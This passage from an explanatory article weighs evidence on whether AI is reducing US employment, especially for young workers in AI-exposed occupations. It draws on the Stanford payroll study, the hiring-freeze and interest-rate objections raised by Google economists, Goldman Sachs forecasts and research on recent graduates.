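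Only six months of Amodei's four-year window had passed by the time of the finding, so his forecast has not failed. However, its most alarming reading, in which the damage would arrive after a single year, was wrong.

Forecasters don't expect such high unemployment in 2027 either. Carbonaro cites predictions for that year of about 4.1% from J.P. Morgan, 4.3% from the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters and 4.5% from the Congressional Budget Office. Such forecasts are poor at anticipating sudden changes like the one Amodei warned about.

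## The economists who see displacement beginning or delayed

Economists who think AI is displacing workers, or soon will, mostly accept that it has not disrupted the labor market as a whole. Three researchers at Stanford see signs that young people have already lost jobs to it, though too few to stand out in national totals. Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs think AI has caused only slight job losses so far and expect most losses to come in a downturn.

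### The payroll study

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They follow the same firms from month to month, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at any time. The records show employees' ages and, in most cases, their job titles, and there are enough of them to study 22-to-25-year-olds in particular kinds of job. The household survey behind the Budget Lab's report is too small to do this well. The researchers divide occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using the same scores from Eloundou and colleagues that the Budget Lab used.

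Their best-known figure is the 16% relative decline in the November 2025 version of the study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm at the same time, so that a company's general troubles would not look like an effect of AI. Suppose a bank has a bad year and employs 10% fewer young people in its least exposed jobs and 25% fewer in its most exposed ones. The exposed jobs keep 75% of their young workers and the others keep 90%, a relative decline of about 17%. The actual fall in employment can be much smaller than the relative decline. Employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6% since late 2022.

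In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen changed their headline figure to one that needs no statistical model. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports this as a gap of 19%, because if employment in each group started at 100, it ended at 89 in the first and 110 in the second, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The gap by the same measure was 15% in July 2025. The earlier figure of 16% came from a comparison within firms, so it is not directly comparable with the 19%.

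A gap of this size can easily go unnoticed in a national total. Early-career workers held about 7% of the jobs in the sample in November 2022, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths. If employment of early-career workers in those two fifths had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, the sample would have had only about 0.9% more jobs. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

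Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The decline was also steeper in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience, which would explain why older workers in the same occupations have done better. But the evidence for the part of this theory about textbook knowledge disappears once they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

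The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* has published monthly updates since June 2026, based on 25,000 firms. In the update of 21 October, early-career employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen over the past year by 5.4% for women and 3.1% for men, faster than the average since ChatGPT's release. However, young women's employment also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, where AI is an unlikely cause. The gap in women's employment growth between the two fifths was therefore 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 5.8 points a year since November 2022. The least exposed fifth holds only about 6% of the sample's jobs, so its figures may be erratic. Still, the newest data for young women look more like a general slump than the earlier data did.

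### The hiring-freeze objection

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that a general slowdown in hiring could produce the same pattern without AI. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in reassuring people about AI, but anyone can check their main example.

A hiring freeze that applies to workers of every age can shrink the youngest group while leaving older groups the same size. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, so 400 are aged 22-25. Employers then hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. The 100 workers who were 25 turn 26 and leave the group, and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group falls by 25%, to 300. The 26-30 group loses its 30-year-olds but gains the workers who were 25, so it stays at 500.

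A slowdown milder than a complete freeze has a similar effect if it lasts. If employers hired 20% fewer 22-year-olds each year than before, the youngest group would be 5% smaller after one year and 20% smaller after four, which is about the size of the gap in the payroll data. The older groups would not shrink until the smaller cohorts turned 26. Stable employment among experienced workers is therefore weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it first appears, because a general hiring slowdown would also leave them unaffected for several years.

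Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs below the rate needed to replace those who leave the group, but did not do so for other workers. They also find a similar gap between exposed and unexposed workers in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18-to-21-year-olds. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and a general hiring freeze could therefore reduce the 22-to-25 group more in those jobs. Where exposed and unexposed workers start at similar ages, an equally deep freeze should affect both alike.

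That is a good answer to the idea that hiring slowed equally everywhere. But Iscenko and Curto Millet claim that it slowed most in exposed occupations, for reasons unrelated to AI. The effect of aging on the group's size doesn't show whether they are right, because the group would shrink in the same way if employers hired fewer juniors because of AI. The dispute therefore depends on why hiring fell, and the main evidence is when it fell.

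### Interest rates and timing

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. In software development and customer service, the two occupations that the payroll study used as examples, almost half of the decline in young people's employment had happened by June 2023. Companies could not build software on ChatGPT's model until March 2023, and OpenAI did not sell a version with corporate security guarantees until that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

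Higher interest rates could also have hit exposed occupations harder. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs. They also found that postings for junior and senior roles fell roughly in parallel. If AI were replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen faster.

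In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen answered in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that occupations more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. In the August version of the study, early-career employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.9 points relative to the least exposed, and by 17.8 points after the researchers controlled for interest rates.

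This weakens the interest-rate explanation without ruling it out. The sensitivity scores come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly capture effects on industries that produce goods, as the researchers acknowledge, so they may understate what happened to office employers in 2022. The Stanford researchers took the scores from a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens and colleagues, which Iscenko and Curto Millet also cite for its finding that changes in monetary policy disproportionately affect workers whose tasks are easy to automate.

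The Stanford researchers largely conceded the point about timing. When they controlled for overall changes at each firm, the decline for young workers in exposed jobs became notable only in 2024. They accepted that other factors probably explained at least part of the earlier fall. SIEPR considers AI a more plausible cause from 2024 onward, because by then the models were much better and more companies used them.

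The 2024 date is somewhat uncertain because it comes from the comparison within firms, and those estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method when the researchers improved their data in August. The estimates still point toward a decline for young workers in exposed jobs, but their precision depends on which firms the researchers include.

Interest rates explain the later period less well, because the gap kept growing after rates stabilized and then came down. A return to normal after the pandemic doesn't explain it well either. Exposed occupations boomed relative to others in 2020, but by November 2022 they had fallen back to roughly their 2018-2019 position, and they have since dropped about 17 points below it. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*.

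That article also said that the pattern had held up against every major counterargument. But two months later, the revised study reported that the relative decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth shrinks from 18 points to 9 when the researchers account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Part of the decline may therefore come from a weak market for graduates in general, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their education. But AI may also be especially good at the kind of work graduates do, in which case controlling for education removes some of AI's own effect. The two explanations are hard to separate with this data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

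ADP's clients also may not represent the country. In the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey than the CPS, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 is only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. In the payroll data, it is 13.2 points over a comparable period. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may account for some of the difference. The rest may be because some of the young people missing from ADP's firms found similar work elsewhere, in which case the payroll figures overstate how many were harmed.

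### Goldman Sachs and the next downturn

Goldman Sachs's economists wrote in November 2026 that the feared wave of AI layoffs had not arrived that year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). They expect the current "low-hire, low-fire" labor market to last one more year before displacement has a larger effect. In September employers hired 5.4 million people, or 3.4% of payrolls, and laid off 1.6 million, or 1%. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record.

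Such a market is harder on people looking for a first job than on people who already have one. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) notes that young adults depend on new vacancies and are often the first to suffer when hiring slows. This supports the hiring-freeze objection, since young people would struggle in such a market even without AI. But another St. Louis Fed article, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment in the bank's district to "AI job demand".

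Goldman bases its case for a delay on earlier automation. Lichtenberg notes that recessions in the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 each reduced the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as secretary or machine operator, and it never recovered. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, found that automation eliminates few jobs in a healthy economy but that the losses accelerate in slowdowns. He estimated in October 2026 that up to 9% of workers could be "displaced during the AI transition".

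The 9% is a ceiling, and it counts everyone who would have to find a new job, even if they would not all be unemployed at the same time. The Miami Herald puts it at 15 million workers. If they lost their jobs evenly over ten years, that would be 125,000 a month, less than a tenth of current monthly layoffs. Over a two-year recession, it would be 625,000 a month, in addition to the recession's usual job losses. The second case could produce unemployment on the scale Amodei described, but only if most of those workers took a long time to find new jobs.

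Goldman Sachs (2026) estimated in April that AI had reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the past year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. So the bank also thinks displacement has begun, but the effects it estimates are so far too small to expect the Budget Lab's measures to detect them.

History supports the theory, and Gimbel also expects a recession to be the next big test. But Goldman forecasts growth of 2.4% and no recession in 2027, so that test may not come soon. When it does, economists will have to separate job losses caused by AI from those caused by falling demand, just as they are now trying to separate the effects of AI from those of the 2022 interest-rate increases.

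### Exposed graduates, unemployed graduates and missing jobs

Three pieces of research from the last few months of 2026 seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the Census Bureau, sorts new graduates by how exposed their major is to AI. For the most exposed, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because people moved into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu, however, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment that summer. Irwin and Brown reported that two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if earlier growth had continued.

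All three could be right, because employment can fall without much change in unemployment. Suppose that of 100 graduates in an exposed major, 90 have jobs, five are looking for one and five are neither working nor looking. The unemployment rate is 5 out of 95, or 5.3%. If a worse market sent five of the 90 to graduate school instead, employment would fall five points, to 85%, but unemployment would rise only to 5 out of 90, or 5.6%. Fairlie and Wu also count people who want a job but aren't looking, but exclude anyone enrolled in school. A graduate who settles for a job in a shop isn't unemployed by any definition, so only earnings data would show the loss.

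The two studies of graduates also cover different people. Fairlie and Wu's main results cover all recent graduates aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's. If the most exposed majors made up a fifth of that group and their unemployment rate rose by five percentage points, the overall rate would rise by one point, which a household survey could easily miss.

Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with the four previous years because economists don't agree on when AI use at work became widespread. This makes sense for detecting a sudden jump in 2026, but if AI began to reduce hiring in 2024, as the payroll study suggests, two of the four comparison years already include some of the harm, and the increase in 2026 would look smaller. Across occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment was linked to the availability of remote work, which other economists have proposed as a reason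 firms now prefer experienced staff.

The missing-jobs estimate compares white-collar employment across all ages with its trend from 2005 to 2019. If that growth had continued, there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs instead of 31.9 million. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that growth would have continued at the same pace, which is doubtful with an aging population and less immigration. The actual employment figures are better evidence. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

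They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. Iscenko and Curto Millet had found no such shift away from junior jobs, but their data ended in August 2025 and grouped jobs by occupation. If the newer pattern lasts, it would weaken one of their better arguments.

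Of the three, the Census paper gives the most reason to worry about AI specifically. It distinguishes between graduates by their exposure to AI, and it reports a 13% fall in earnings that would not show up in the unemployment rate or a count of jobs.

### Common ground with the Budget Lab

None of these studies is a reply to the Budget Lab. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite its report as agreeing with their finding that AI has not caused widespread job losses, and they thank Gimbel and Kinder for their comments. In February they recommended the report to readers, along with the paper by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who cite the Budget Lab to support their case against the payroll study.

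Gimbel and Kinder accept that AI may have hurt some groups, in what Fortune (2025) called "lightning strikes" rather than "house fires". The Stanford researchers don't claim to have ruled out the Budget Lab's other explanation, a weak job market, and they call their results descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI has caused.
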